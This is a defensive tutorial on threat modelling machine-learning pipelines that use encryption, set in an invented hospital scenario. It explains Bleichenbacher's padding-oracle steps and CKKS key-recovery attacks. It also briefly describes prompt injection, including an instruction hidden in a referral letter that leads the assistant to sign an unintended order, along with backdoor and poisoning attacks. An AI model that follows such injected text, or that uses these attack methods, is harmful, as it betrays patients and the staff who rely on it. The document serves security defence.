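# Threat modelling for machine-learning pipelines that use cryptography: adversarial inputs, side channels and known failures

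## What cryptography promises a machine-learning system, and on what conditions

Threat modelling is the practice of working out how someone could attack a system and what to do about it. It produces a threat model, which is a written account of what the system protects, from whom, what those attackers can do and see, and what the account leaves out. Machine-learning systems make threat modelling harder because they depend on data that strangers can influence. Many of them now also depend on cryptography, such as encryption of data in transit, computation on encrypted data, signed model files, and hardware that keeps a running program secret from the machine's owner. The guarantee each tool provides holds only under stated conditions. Hostile data, or behaviour that an outsider can observe, may break one of these conditions even if the cipher itself remains sound.

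A hypothetical group of hospitals wants a shared classifier for medical scans. To train it, each hospital computes a model update from its own patients' data, and a coordinating server learns only the sum of the updates. A vendor signs the finished model file. The hospitals then send encrypted scans to a cloud server, which runs the classifier on them without decrypting them and returns an encrypted answer. A language-model assistant reads the results and can sign orders for further tests. Even if every cryptographic tool in this system works as specified, a patient may still get the wrong diagnosis or lose her privacy.

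### The vocabulary

An asset is anything whose exposure, alteration or loss would do harm. In the hospital example, the scans, the model's parameters and the signing keys are obvious assets. The correctness of a diagnosis is also an asset, even though it isn't stored in a file. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on engineering systems with machine-learning components, sorts security requirements into the usual three categories: confidentiality (only authorised people can read information), integrity (only authorised people can create or change it) and availability (the system works when people need it).

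A trust boundary is a line on a system diagram where data passes between parties or components that do not fully trust each other. The line is harder to draw around a model than around a database. In the chapter's example, users of an image-sharing site have no direct access to the moderation model, but they can still query it by uploading a picture and watching whether the site flags it. Any part of a system that answers an attacker's chosen queries is an oracle, even if each answer carries a single bit.

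An adversarial input is data that an attacker chooses in order to make a learned model, or the code around it, misbehave. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a model that has already been trained. If f is the model, x an unaltered scan and o the output the attacker wants, the attacker looks for a change δ, too small for a radiologist to notice, such that f(x + δ) = o. An attacker who has the model's parameters can search for δ using gradients, which show how the output responds to each pixel. An attacker who sees only confidence scores can still find one by trial and error, but this takes many queries.

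Poisoning targets the training data. The attacker may want to make the model useless in general or to plant one chosen mistake, which can take only a few mislabelled examples. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users, and within 24 hours of its release in 2016 some of them had taught it to produce antisemitic statements. Prompt injection is text that a language model should treat as data but follows as an instruction, such as a line of tiny print on a violent image that tells the moderation model to ignore the rest and answer no.

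Outsized values belong in the same family, though they get less attention. Encrypted arithmetic works within a fixed numeric range, and a scan with extreme pixel values can push an intermediate result out of that range. This overflow corrupts the decrypted answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), indexes attacks including evasion, half a dozen kinds of poisoning, prompt extraction and attacks on a model's energy use, but has no entry for overflow in encrypted computation. A team that works only from a machine-learning checklist will therefore probably miss it.

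It is less clear how much of this happens outside laboratories. According to *Security and Privacy*, essentially all sophisticated evasion attacks come from academics showing that they are feasible. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks have been demonstrated under real-world conditions and are growing steadily more sophisticated. Both can be true, since a researcher who puts stickers on a real road sign is working under real-world conditions. Ordinary troublemakers, however, have carried out crude poisoning and have got chatbots to recite their confidential instructions. A threat model should probably include these two attacks whoever the attacker is, and finely tuned evasion only where someone stands to gain enough from it.

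A side channel leaks information through timing, size, memory access, power or errors rather than through the intended output. *Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023) also lists sound and light. For a model that answers over a network, size and timing are the first concerns, because anyone on the network path can record them without access to the machine.

### The tools

Seven tools recur in these pipelines. Six offer unusual guarantees, and the seventh is TLS, the familiar protocol behind secure web pages. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the current version, which is designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery between a client and a server.

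| Tool | What it hides or proves | From whom, or to whom | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Hides messages in transit; proves that they come from the right server and that nobody has altered them | Hides from anyone on the network; proves to the client | What either end does with the data; the length and timing of messages |
| Homomorphic encryption | Hides a client's data while a server computes on it | The server | Whether the server ran the agreed computation; whether the data fit the numeric range; what the client gives away after decrypting |
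| Secure two-party computation | Hides each party's input, such as a hospital's scan and a vendor's model, while the two compute a joint result | The other party | What the result itself reveals; whether an input is honest; cheating, unless the protocol allows for it |
| Secure aggregation | Hides each participant's model update and shows only the sum | The coordinating server | Whether any single update is honest; what the sum reveals |
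| Trusted execution environment with attestation | Hides a running program and its data; proves which software the hardware is running | Hides from the machine's operator; proves to a remote user | Flaws in that software; many side channels; physical attacks beyond those the maker planned for |
| Digital signature | Proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes; hides nothing | Anyone with the public key | Whether the bytes are safe or true; whether somebody stole the key or tricked its holder |
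| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves a statement, for example that a certain model produced a certain answer, and hides the secret data behind it | The verifier | Anything outside the statement, such as whether the model is accurate or the input genuine |

None of the seven hides an answer from the person entitled to it, and the answer itself can leak private information. In a membership inference attack, someone queries a model to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. This works because models tend to be more confident near examples they have seen. *Security and Privacy* mentions a related demonstration on a model trained on medical discharge records, in which academics used part of a patient's history to recover sensitive facts such as a diagnosis of schizophrenia. According to the chapter, there is no known case of a criminal carrying out such an attack. Still, any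 hospital in the example could try it on the other hospitals' patients, even through a perfectly encrypted connection.

An assumption list is useful alongside a threat model. It is a table of every condition that a cryptographic guarantee needs and the ways each condition could fail. Most of the work of threat modelling is finding those failures.

### Semi-honest and malicious attackers

Some guarantees hold only if the other party follows the protocol. A semi-honest attacker ("honest-but-curious" in many papers) follows it but tries to learn more than it should from what it sees. A malicious attacker may deviate from it in any way.

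A semi-honest operator of the cloud server that classifies encrypted scans runs the right model on every scan and returns the true result. The operator also keeps every ciphertext, records how many each hospital sends and when, and looks for patterns. Standard homomorphic encryption protects the content of the scans from this operator. Its formal guarantee is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA), which means that an attacker who can encrypt any messages they choose still cannot tell, noticeably better than by guessing, which of two messages a given ciphertext contains.

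A malicious operator of the same machine could return ciphertexts of its own making and watch how the hospital's software responds. IND-CPA does not protect against this, because its definition gives the attacker no information about decryption results. In *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026) say the honest-but-curious assumption is often overly optimistic in practice. They recovered a client's secret key by observing only whether the client accepted each result or retried.

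A better homomorphic scheme would not be enough to close the gap, because no homomorphic scheme can meet the stronger standard, IND-CCA, in its full form. That standard allows the attacker to obtain decryptions of any ciphertext except the target. Computing on encrypted data turns one valid ciphertext into another, related one, so an attacker can alter the target this way, ask for the decryption of the altered version, and work back to the original message.

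A hospital may have good reasons to expect its vendor to follow the protocol, such as a contract or the vendor's reputation. Those reasons don't apply to an intruder who has taken over the vendor's server. A threat model that treats the server as semi-honest should also cover what happens if the server stops following the protocol.

### Bleichenbacher's attack

The standard example of a security guarantee that failed even though the cipher was sound dates from 1998 and comes from outside machine learning. RSA is a public-key cipher. Anyone can encrypt a number m with the public values n and e by computing c = m^e mod n, and the holder of the private exponent d recovers m as c^d mod n. SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS, used RSA to encrypt the secret from which client and server derived their session keys. The plaintext had to follow a format called PKCS #1: a byte of value 0, a byte of value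 2, at least eight non-zero bytes of padding, another zero byte, and then the data. A server that decrypted a message and found the wrong format sent back an alert.

In *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, Bleichenbacher used that alert as an oracle.

1. The attacker records a ciphertext c from somebody else's connection.
2. The attacker picks a number s and sends the server c·s^e mod n. Because RSA preserves multiplication, this decrypts to ms mod n, although the attacker does not know m.
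3. If the server raises no format alert, ms mod n must begin with the bytes 0 and 2. It therefore lies between 2B and 3B, where B = 2^(8(k−2)) and k is the length of n in bytes.
4. So for some whole number r, (2B + rn)/s ≤ m < (3B + rn)/s. The attacker intersects these ranges with the ones already found, picks a new s, and repeats until a single value of m remains.

Bleichenbacher expected to need about a million (2^20) queries for a 1024-bit key. By his formula, nearly all of them are needed to find the first few accepted messages. After that, each halving of the remaining range takes about eleven queries on his more pessimistic figures. His tests with 512-bit and 1024-bit keys took between 300,000 and 2 million queries. He ran them against an oracle he had written himself, so they are good evidence that the algorithm works, but they don't show how long a busy server would accept the traffic.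 Real servers did leak the necessary bit: Hal Finney checked three for him, and two leaked it. One of those two made all the right checks but leaked the bit by sending different alerts for different failures.

The attack did not require factoring n. SSL's handshake ended with strong authentication that the attacker could not have passed, but the alert arrived before that step. Security depended on outsiders being unable to tell whether a ciphertext decrypted to well-formed data. That condition failed, and the protocol's documentation had not stated it.

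Bleichenbacher recognized that the obvious fix, sending the same alert for every failure, might not be enough. A server that checks the format first, and a signature only if the format is right, takes longer over well-formed messages, so an attacker can identify them by timing the response. A quarter of a century later, Kario found implementations that were vulnerable to timing alone. In M2Crypto, a Python wrapper around the OpenSSL library, a malformed message raised an exception, which changed the duration of a 155-microsecond call by about 0.6 microseconds. That difference was enough to decrypt a message in 163,000 queries, or about nine hours on an ordinary laptop. Much machine-learning code is also written in Python, where raising an exception on bad input is normal style.

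TLS 1.3 dropped this use of RSA. For TLS 1.2, *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026) forbids clients to offer it and servers to select it, partly because variants of the attack appear every few years and the countermeasure is hard to implement correctly.

### Three ways in which inputs and cryptography interact

The same pattern recurs in machine-learning pipelines. The cipher remains unbroken, but an input, a learned component or a visible reaction violates a condition of its guarantee. These three cases have different remedies, so it helps to separate them.

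Sometimes an input violates the conditions that a cryptographic guarantee depends on. Bleichenbacher's crafted ciphertexts did this to SSL, and a scan with extreme pixel values can do it to a classifier that runs on encrypted data, even by accident. A learned component can also violate such a condition. A signature is evidence of a doctor's decision only if a doctor made one, but an assistant that follows an instruction hidden in a referral letter will sign an order that no doctor intended, and the signature will verify. The remedy is to enforce the condition, for example by checking pixel values before encryption. However, that check runs on the sender's machine, so it gives little protection if the sender is the attacker.

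In other cases the guarantee holds completely, and the cryptography hides hostile inputs from inspection. The defences in *Security and Privacy* include smoothing images to remove adversarial noise, watching for large numbers of unusual queries, and tracing training data to the people who supplied it. Each is harder, or impossible, when the defender cannot read the data. The cloud server could run a noise detector on an encrypted scan, but the result would also be encrypted under the hospital's key. Secure aggregation conceals a poisoned update from the server that adds up the updates, and the chapter warns that detailed tracing may be incompatible with privacy goals in such joint training. A stronger cipher does not solve these problems, so the team has to put the check where the plaintext is still readable, have participants prove something about their inputs, or accept the risk in writing.

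In the remaining case, a side channel leaks what the encryption and the input controls were both meant to protect. This can happen even when every input is well formed and every check passes. For instance, TLS encrypts the assistant's replies but does not hide their length unless one of the endpoints adds padding, so somebody who records lengths and delays may be able to infer what a reply was about. Padding and fixed response times reduce the leak, but they use more bandwidth and slow down replies.

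Fixing one of these problems can create another. Suppose the hospital guards against overflow with an ordinary range check, decrypting each result and resending the scan if the scores are implausible. If the server can see the retry, the check also gives it the oracle that Bian and colleagues needed.

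## First step: draw the pipeline and choose the frameworks

The first step is to draw the system in more detail than usual. Ordinary system diagrams show where data goes, but they leave out the retry that gave Bian and colleagues their oracle, because a hospital that resends a scan is sending the same data along the same arrow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* lists the four questions on which practitioners base threat modelling: what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether the resulting work is good enough. The drawing answers the first question, and frameworks, which are published lists of threats or attacks, help with the second.

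### How to draw it

1. List the assets. Zeltser, in *Making Sense of Security for AI*, sorts them into eight classes: platforms that run models, coding and orchestration tools, AI-generated code, traffic to and from AI services, models, training data, data in use at run time, and the identities of AI agents. Cryptographic keys have no class of their own, so add them, along with assets that nobody stores anywhere, such as a correct diagnosis.
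2. Draw every data flow from collection to output, with a separate arrow for each direction. Include training. In Microsoft's guidance for AI systems, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, put the stores of training data and the machines that host them within the scope of the threat model.
3. Mark the trust boundaries. Marshall and colleagues advise teams to assume that someone has already compromised both the training data and its provider. A hospital that would normally draw one line around its own network then needs another between its scan archive and the training software. They also point out that many attacks begin with legitimate access to a model's interface, so a line belongs between a logged-in user and the model.
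4. For each key, write down who makes it, where it stays, which software uses it, and who can cause that use without holding the key.
5. Mark every place where data is in plaintext, including memory, temporary files and logs. An error log that records implausible scores is a plaintext copy of a patient's result.
6. Mark every reaction that depends on a decryption, such as an error message, a retry, a closed connection or a delay. Note who can choose the ciphertext and who can see the reaction. Anyone who can do both has an oracle.

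### The hospital example

In this invented example, twelve hospitals train a scan classifier together. In each round, every hospital sends a coordinating server an update hidden under random masks, which cancel when the server adds the updates. A vendor tunes the resulting model on its own data and signs the model file. A cloud company then runs the model on scans that the hospitals encrypt with CKKS. This is the homomorphic encryption scheme most used for neural networks, and it computes approximately on real numbers.

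The hospitals use CKKS with a ring dimension N of 2^14, meaning that each polynomial in a ciphertext has 2^14 coefficients. One ciphertext can carry N/2 real numbers, in this case 8,192. A scan of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 values, so it needs at least 32 ciphertexts. The cloud company can count the ciphertexts and roughly estimate the size of each scan.

The same company hosts the assistant, a language model in a confidential virtual machine. A confidential virtual machine runs inside a trusted execution environment, so the company should be unable to read its memory. Doctors connect to the assistant over TLS and ask it to explain results, and it can sign orders for follow-up tests.

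| Data flow | Protection | Who can read it | Reaction that depends on a decryption or signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner or outside clinic to hospital archive: scans, referral letters | TLS at most | Hospital staff and software | The archive may close a TLS connection |
| Hospital to coordinating server: model update | Secure aggregation | The sending hospital; the server reads only the sum | The round completes or fails |
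| Coordinating server to vendor: trained model | TLS | The server and the vendor | Either end may close the connection |
| Vendor to cloud server: tuned model | Signature | The vendor and the cloud company | The server loads the file or rejects it |
| Hospital to cloud server: scan | CKKS, inside TLS | The sending hospital | None from CKKS, since the server cannot decrypt |
| Cloud server to hospital: scores | CKKS, inside TLS | The receiving hospital | The hospital accepts the scores or sends the scan again |
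| Hospital to assistant: scores, letters, questions | TLS into the confidential machine | The hospital and the software in the machine | The machine answers or closes the connection |
| Assistant to doctor: explanation | TLS | The doctor and the software in the machine | The doctor's software may close the connection |
| Assistant to ordering system: follow-up order | Signature, inside TLS | The hospital and the software in the machine | The system accepts the order or rejects it |

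Most of these reactions are harmless. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, so an attacker learns nothing new by watching the cloud server reject a forged model file. TLS 1.3 closes a connection when a message fails to decrypt, and the next connection has fresh keys, so an attacker gets one try per set of keys. The hospital's reaction to the returned scores is more dangerous. The cloud server chooses the ciphertext it returns, sees whether the hospital resends the scan, and can repeat this for as long as the hospital keeps the same CKKS key, which could be months.

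The keys need a table of their own.

| Key | Who makes it, and where it stays | What uses it | Who can cause its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking secrets | Each pair of hospitals (66 pairs); at both hospitals | Training software, in every round | The coordinating server, by starting a round |
| Model-signing key | The vendor; at the vendor | The vendor's release process | Anyone who can slip a file into that process |
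| CKKS secret key | Each hospital makes its own; at the hospital | Software that decrypts the scores | The cloud server, by sending a reply |
| CKKS evaluation keys, which are public | Each hospital; copies at the cloud server | The encrypted computation | The hospital, by sending a scan |
| TLS key of the assistant | Software in the confidential machine; inside it | Every new connection | Anyone who can connect |
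| Attestation key | The processor's maker; in the chip | Statements about which software is running | Software that requests a statement |
| Order-signing key | The hospitals; inside the confidential machine | The assistant | Anyone whose text the assistant reads |

An attacker can misuse the order-signing key without stealing it, by hiding an instruction in a referral letter. The drawing also shows that the cloud company holds the tuned model in plaintext, because only the scans are encrypted with CKKS. If the vendor regards the model as a trade secret, the team has found a conflict before examining any attacks.

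### What each framework finds

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE in 1999, and Microsoft popularised it through a 2004 book. The name stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team checks each arrow in the diagram for all six threats. In the hospital example, these include a stranger who poses as a clinic, a cloud server that alters scores, and a doctor who denies having approved an order. Following a mechanical method helps a tired team avoid skipping an arrow.

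Infosecurity Magazine objects that STRIDE assumes deterministic software, while a language model may behave differently on each trial. The article adds that prompt injection exploits the model's intended function, so such attacks are unlikely to be fully preventable and a team can offer only statistical assurance. This objection is serious for the assistant but matters less for the classifier, which gives nearly the same scores each time it receives the same scan. However, a wrong answer from the classifier to a subtly altered scan does not clearly fit any of STRIDE's six categories.

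Marshall and colleagues deal with this by matching each attack on a model to a conventional security threat and giving it a severity. They treat an input crafted to produce a chosen wrong label as remote elevation of privilege, rated critical, and random misclassification as temporary denial of service, rated important. The parallels are loose, since a patient whose altered scan reads as healthy has gained no privilege in the usual sense, but they give a security team somewhere to record the threat. The guidance dates from November 2019, years before hospitals could have considered an assistant that signs orders.

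NIST's taxonomy of 2025 is better suited to working out which attacks a particular outsider could carry out. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models such as the classifier, they list six capabilities:

- control of some training data;
- control of the model's parameters;
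- control of the inputs to the deployed model;
- control of the training labels, or the lack of it;
- control of the source code;
- query access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions.

The outside clinic in the hospital example shows why this is useful. It contributes scans for training and later sends scans for diagnosis, so it controls data at both stages. An attacker needs both for a backdoor, in which the model learns to give a wrong answer whenever an input contains a chosen pattern. If the hospital's own radiologists label the clinic's scans, the clinic is limited to poisoning that works without control of the labels, which Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning. With STRIDE, a team would probably have written only "tampering" against the clinic's arrow.

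The taxonomy also distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, black-box attackers, who have little beyond query access, and gray-box attackers, who fall in between. Each hospital in the example is a gray-box attacker because it keeps the last jointly trained version of the model and lacks only the vendor's tuning. In November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition, open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, which act on their own, and it has a separate index for them. The draft is therefore worth reading when modelling threats to the assistant, but the 2025 edition remains the settled reference.

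ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It sorts attacks into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the means of achieving them). According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, two tactics are specific to AI. One covers the level of access an attacker has to a model, and the other preparation, such as training a substitute model on which to develop an attack offline.

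The May 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to MITRE (2026). CyberDefenders counts about 170 techniques, including sub-techniques. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS now has monthly releases, so the team should record in the threat model which release it used.

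For the hospitals, the most useful part of ATLAS may be its maturity labels. MITRE marks a technique as feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A team can filter by label to see which of its threats have already occurred elsewhere. The case studies need more caution. EC-Council, a security training company, counts 57 and calls them all real-world, but Vassilev and colleagues note that the malware-evasion cases they took from ATLAS were researchers' demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

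OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, ranks the main risks of language-model applications in one top-ten list and those of agents in another. A developer can read both lists in an afternoon. In the hospital example, entries such as prompt injection and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than its job needs) apply to the assistant. The lists are much less useful for the encrypted classifier.

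Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed LINDDUN, which a team applies arrow by arrow, like STRIDE, to find privacy threats. It has seven categories: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability, and non-compliance. In this pipeline, the cloud company could link ciphertexts arriving from a hospital to encrypted traffic soon afterwards between that hospital and the assistant, without reading either. Non-repudiation reverses STRIDE's concern about repudiation. A hospital wants proof that a doctor signed an order, but a patient may not want lasting proof that someone ordered a test for a stigmatised disease.

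The hospitals need something like LINDDUN because Marshall and colleagues classify membership inference as a privacy issue and leave the response to a privacy team. If the hospitals have no such team, nobody will be responsible for dealing with the threat.

### Two frameworks on the encrypted scan and its reply

The limits of these frameworks are easiest to see when a hospital sends an encrypted scan to the cloud server and receives encrypted scores.

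Using STRIDE, the team notes that a stranger might pose as the server or a hospital, so it requires TLS certificates at both ends. TLS also prevents tampering on the network, but the server itself can still return another model's answer or a fabricated ciphertext. The cloud company signs nothing, so it could deny having returned a wrong score. It could also refuse to answer. CKKS prevents disclosure of the scan, but the number and timing of the ciphertexts remain visible. Obtaining the secret key would be a major elevation of privilege for the server, but the team sees no way for it to do so.

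The notes are almost all correct, but they miss the reaction attack. They list the crafted ciphertext as tampering, where it looks like a threat to one diagnosis. They omit the retry because it reveals nothing about the patient. Bian and colleagues' attack combines the two to recover the key. STRIDE covers key recovery under information disclosure, but a team that considers one arrow and one category at a time has no prompt to connect the ciphertext with the retry.

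Microsoft's review questions could even make the pipeline less secure. Marshall and colleagues tell teams to define a well-formed input and decide what to do with inputs that don't meet the definition. Following this advice, the hospital would check pixel values before encryption, which will catch many accidental overflows. But they also ask how a team would notice wrong outputs that raise no error, and the natural answer is the plausibility check and retry that give the server its oracle. None of the questions concerns keys or decryption.

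Only some of the mitigations in the same guidance carry over to encrypted scans. The cloud server can enforce a minimum time between queries, because that requires only a clock, but it cannot validate the content of the queries, because it cannot read them.

The NIST taxonomy yields a different list of threats. A patient or clinic controls an input to the deployed model and can attempt evasion by altering a scan. A hospital employee with a login has query access, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. A busy radiology department could send that many scans within days, and the cloud server cannot check whether they are near-copies of one another. The server also holds the model, so it could swap in a corrupted version and still return well-formed scores. With STRIDE alone, the team would probably have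 missed the altered scans and the query-based attacks.

But the reaction attack does not fit any of the six capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues define query access as submitting inputs to the model and receiving predictions. The malicious server instead queries the hospital's decryption software, and the model need not run. The taxonomy also omits accidental overflow, because it excludes design flaws that cause failures without an attacker.

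These limits are deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues discuss using cryptography to protect training data, and warn that a model trained this way may still leak the data once deployed. They focus on leaks from deployed models, regardless of how training was protected, and leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional security taxonomies. A team that uses the taxonomy as intended has to cover the decryption software by other means.

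They overstate the contrast between the two fields when they describe modern cryptography as often information-theoretically secure, meaning that no amount of computing power would break it, and say that machine learning has no such proofs. CKKS and TLS, as normally used, lack that kind of security because both depend on mathematical problems that researchers believe to be hard. A cryptographic guarantee still comes with a proof under stated assumptions, while most defences for models have only test results behind them, and later attacks have broken many of those defences. The assumption list should therefore record which kind of evidence supports each entry.

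### A workable combination

For a pipeline like this one, the team should probably start with the annotated drawing and apply STRIDE to every arrow. At every decryption, it should also ask whether whoever chose the ciphertext can observe what happens next. The team can find the retry this way without any framework. Next, it should apply the NIST capabilities to each outsider who can reach the training data or the models, then LINDDUN to every arrow, and OWASP's lists to the assistant. ATLAS is most useful at the end, for checking which of the threats have already occurred. The team can rank the threats once the list is complete.

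Nine arrows and six STRIDE categories make 54 entries. LINDDUN's seven categories add 63, because all nine arrows carry patient data or something derived from it, such as the model files. The work is tedious and would take roughly ten to twenty hours of meetings at five to ten minutes an entry, which is a guess. Marshall and colleagues observe that security engineers and data scientists seldom share skills, so both need to attend, and this pipeline also needs someone who knows the encryption library. Three people would spend roughly 30 to 60 working hours in total, plus perhaps two days for one of them to prepare the drawing. If that is too much, the team can apply LINDDUN only to the arrows that leave the hospital. It should still complete the key table and the list of reactions in full, because the other frameworks offer little to replace them.

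## Second step: state what each attacker can do and see

For each place in the drawing from which someone could attack, the team writes down who could be there and what they could do. Cryptographers prove a guarantee against an attacker with a fixed list of powers, so a note such as "malicious insider" is too vague to show whether CKKS protects a scan from that person. The team can tell from a four-column table that lists each attacker's role, how far they can deviate from the protocol, what they can observe, and what they can query and how often.

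| Role in the hospital example | Freedom to deviate | Can observe | Can query, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client: a hospital employee with a login | Can submit any image as a scan | The scores for each image | The classifier, a few hundred times a day |
| Server: the cloud company that runs the classifier | Can return any ciphertext | The tuned model; the number and timing of ciphertexts; whether the hospital sends a scan again | The hospital's decryption software, once per scan, until the hospital changes its key |
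| Fellow participant: another hospital | Can submit any update | The joint model after each round | The training process, once per round |
| Network observer: anyone between a hospital and the cloud | Can delay or drop messages, but cannot alter them unnoticed | The length and timing of TLS messages | Nothing, unless they also have a login |
| Machine operator: cloud staff who run the assistant's host | Can stop and restart the confidential machine | Its timing, memory access and power use | The assistant's software, as often as they can restart or contact it |
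| Supplier of content: an outside clinic | Can write anything in a letter and alter any scan | Perhaps the follow-up order | The assistant, once per letter |

The second column should record what the attacker is technically able to do, not what the team expects them to do. The cloud company's contract requires it to run the right model, but its server can still return any ciphertext.

One attacker may have several roles. The cloud company holds the CKKS ciphertexts and also hosts the assistant, which receives the decrypted scores, so the team should read those two rows together. If the confidential hardware fails, the company has both the ciphertexts and the decrypted scores, and with CKKS it can use them to recover the secret key.

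### Security notions as limits on queries

The four relevant notions all build on the guessing game behind IND-CPA, in which the attacker names two messages, a referee picks one at random and encrypts it, and the attacker guesses which it was. The notions differ in what else the attacker may ask for.

- In IND-CPA, the attacker has the public keys and can encrypt and compute at will. The referee decrypts nothing.
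- In IND-CPA-D, where the D refers to decryption, the attacker may also choose computations and see decrypted results. The referee decrypts only ciphertexts that came from honest encryption and honest computation, and only if both candidate messages would lead to the same result.
- In IND-CVA (chosen-ciphertext verification attack), the attacker may submit any ciphertext, including one that no honest party would produce. The referee replies only that it is valid or invalid.
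- In IND-CCA, the attacker may submit any ciphertext and receive its decryption. In the weaker version, IND-CCA1, this access ends once the referee hands over the target ciphertext. In IND-CCA2 it continues afterwards for every ciphertext except the target.

*Making CKKS More Secure*, an article from the developers of the open-source encryption library OpenFHE, explains why IND-CPA long seemed sufficient for homomorphic encryption. An observer might see further ciphertexts and the encrypted results of computations, but anyone with the public keys can produce those. Decrypted results seemed harmless too, because an attacker who knows the inputs and the computation already knows the answer.

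That last argument fails for CKKS. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials (c₀, c₁), and decryption with the secret key s computes d = c₀ + c₁s modulo a large number q. The result d equals m + e, where m is the message and e is a small error that the encryption needs for security. An exact scheme removes e by rounding, but CKKS leaves it in because real-world data are approximate anyway. Anyone who has the ciphertext and learns d in full can therefore compute c₁s = d − c₀ and, in most cases, solve for s.

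Li and Micciancio (2021) introduced IND-CPA-D in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* to model an attacker who sees decrypted results. Their attack recovered keys from the main open-source libraries within seconds, with everyone following the protocol. In one of their examples, several hospitals upload records encrypted under a common key to a service so that an investigator can ask for statistics. A single legitimate answer may be enough to expose every hospital's records.

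In the hospital example, each hospital has its own key, so one hospital's results don't endanger the others. That would change if someone introduced a common key to simplify key management. The cloud company's double role is a more immediate concern, so each hospital should round its scores or add noise to them before the decryption software passes them to the assistant.

Switching to an exact scheme does not fully solve the problem. According to *Relations Among New CCA Security Notions for Approximate FHE*, by Brzuska, Canard and colleagues, exact schemes also fail IND-CPA-D if decryption errors occur, or an attacker can cause them, with more than negligible probability. This contradicts OpenFHE's older article, which says that exact schemes are unaffected.

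Bian and colleagues point out that IND-CPA-D does not cover the hospital's retry, because it lets an attacker see whole results but only from honestly made ciphertexts. The cloud server can submit ciphertexts of its own making and sees only one bit, which is what IND-CVA describes. Bian and colleagues also cite a homomorphic scheme that met IND-CCA1 but was broken by an IND-CVA attack. IND-CCA1 allows for this because it ends the attacker's decryption access once the attacker receives the target ciphertext, while a real client keeps accepting and rejecting ciphertexts.

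No homomorphic scheme can be IND-CCA2 secure, because an attacker can alter the target ciphertext and have the altered version decrypted. In the standard proof, which *GKS Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) repeats, the attacker adds an encryption of zero to the target, so decryption returns the hidden message.

The schemes in practical use do not meet IND-CCA1 either. A reply to Svetlana in the OpenFHE forum thread *CCA attack resistance of the CKKS scheme* gives the shortest demonstration. The attacker submits the pair (0, 1), which no encryption would produce, for decryption. Decryption computes 0 + 1·s, which is the secret key. Svetlana objected that an attack could hardly be so simple in practice, and the reply was that nobody can say how easy an attack is without a concrete model of the attacker and the system. The four columns provide a basic model of this kind.

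The strongest security notion that researchers have achieved for schemes like CKKS is vCCA-D, a relaxed form of IND-CCA2. Under vCCA-D, the decryption software rejects any ciphertext without a proof of honest computation, and the attacker may not make queries about anything derived from the target ciphertext. Brzuska and colleagues concede that their constructions may not be efficient in general, but they think special classes of computation could be manageable. A hospital that always runs the same classifier might fall into one of these classes, but someone would have to build the system and measure its performance to find out.

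In some designs the server hands part of the computation back to the client, which decrypts an intermediate value, works on it and sends back the encrypted result. Fontaine, Renard and colleagues (2025) study funcCPA, a security notion for this arrangement, and note that it is strictly separate from IND-CPA. If the hospitals' software does this, the server's fourth column needs another entry.

### Why "how often" needs a number

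Some guarantees hold only up to a certain number of queries. Li and Micciancio prove that for any limit of two or more decryptions, there is an approximate scheme that is secure up to that limit and completely insecure once the attacker sees one more. They built the scheme only for the proof, by having each decryption leak one share of the key. In practice, security declines more gradually as the attacker sees more decryptions.

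The usual defence for shared CKKS results is noise flooding, in which the key holder adds fresh random noise to each result before releasing it. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that releasing results this way adds at most √(qn)/(2γ) to the bound on the attacker's chance of winning. Here q is the number of results released (not the modulus above), n is the number of values in each result, and γ is the width of the noise relative to the largest error. For the same protection over 10,000 results instead of 100, γ must be ten times larger, which removes about 3.3 bits of precision from every score. The proof assumes that errors never exceed their stated bound, and Lee and colleagues do not claim to have verified a real CKKS deployment.

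Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues warn in *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* that settings acceptable for a few decryptions can allow a total break when one key is used for about a billion. The fourth column should therefore state a rate and when the count restarts, which is usually when the key changes. "A few hundred a day" comes to about 100,000 queries a year if nobody replaces the key.

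### The assumption list

The attacker table makes it possible to fill in the assumption list. Each row lists one guarantee, the evidence for it, one condition it depends on, who could violate that condition, through what input or observation, and how the violation would be detected. Three rows for the hospital example follow.

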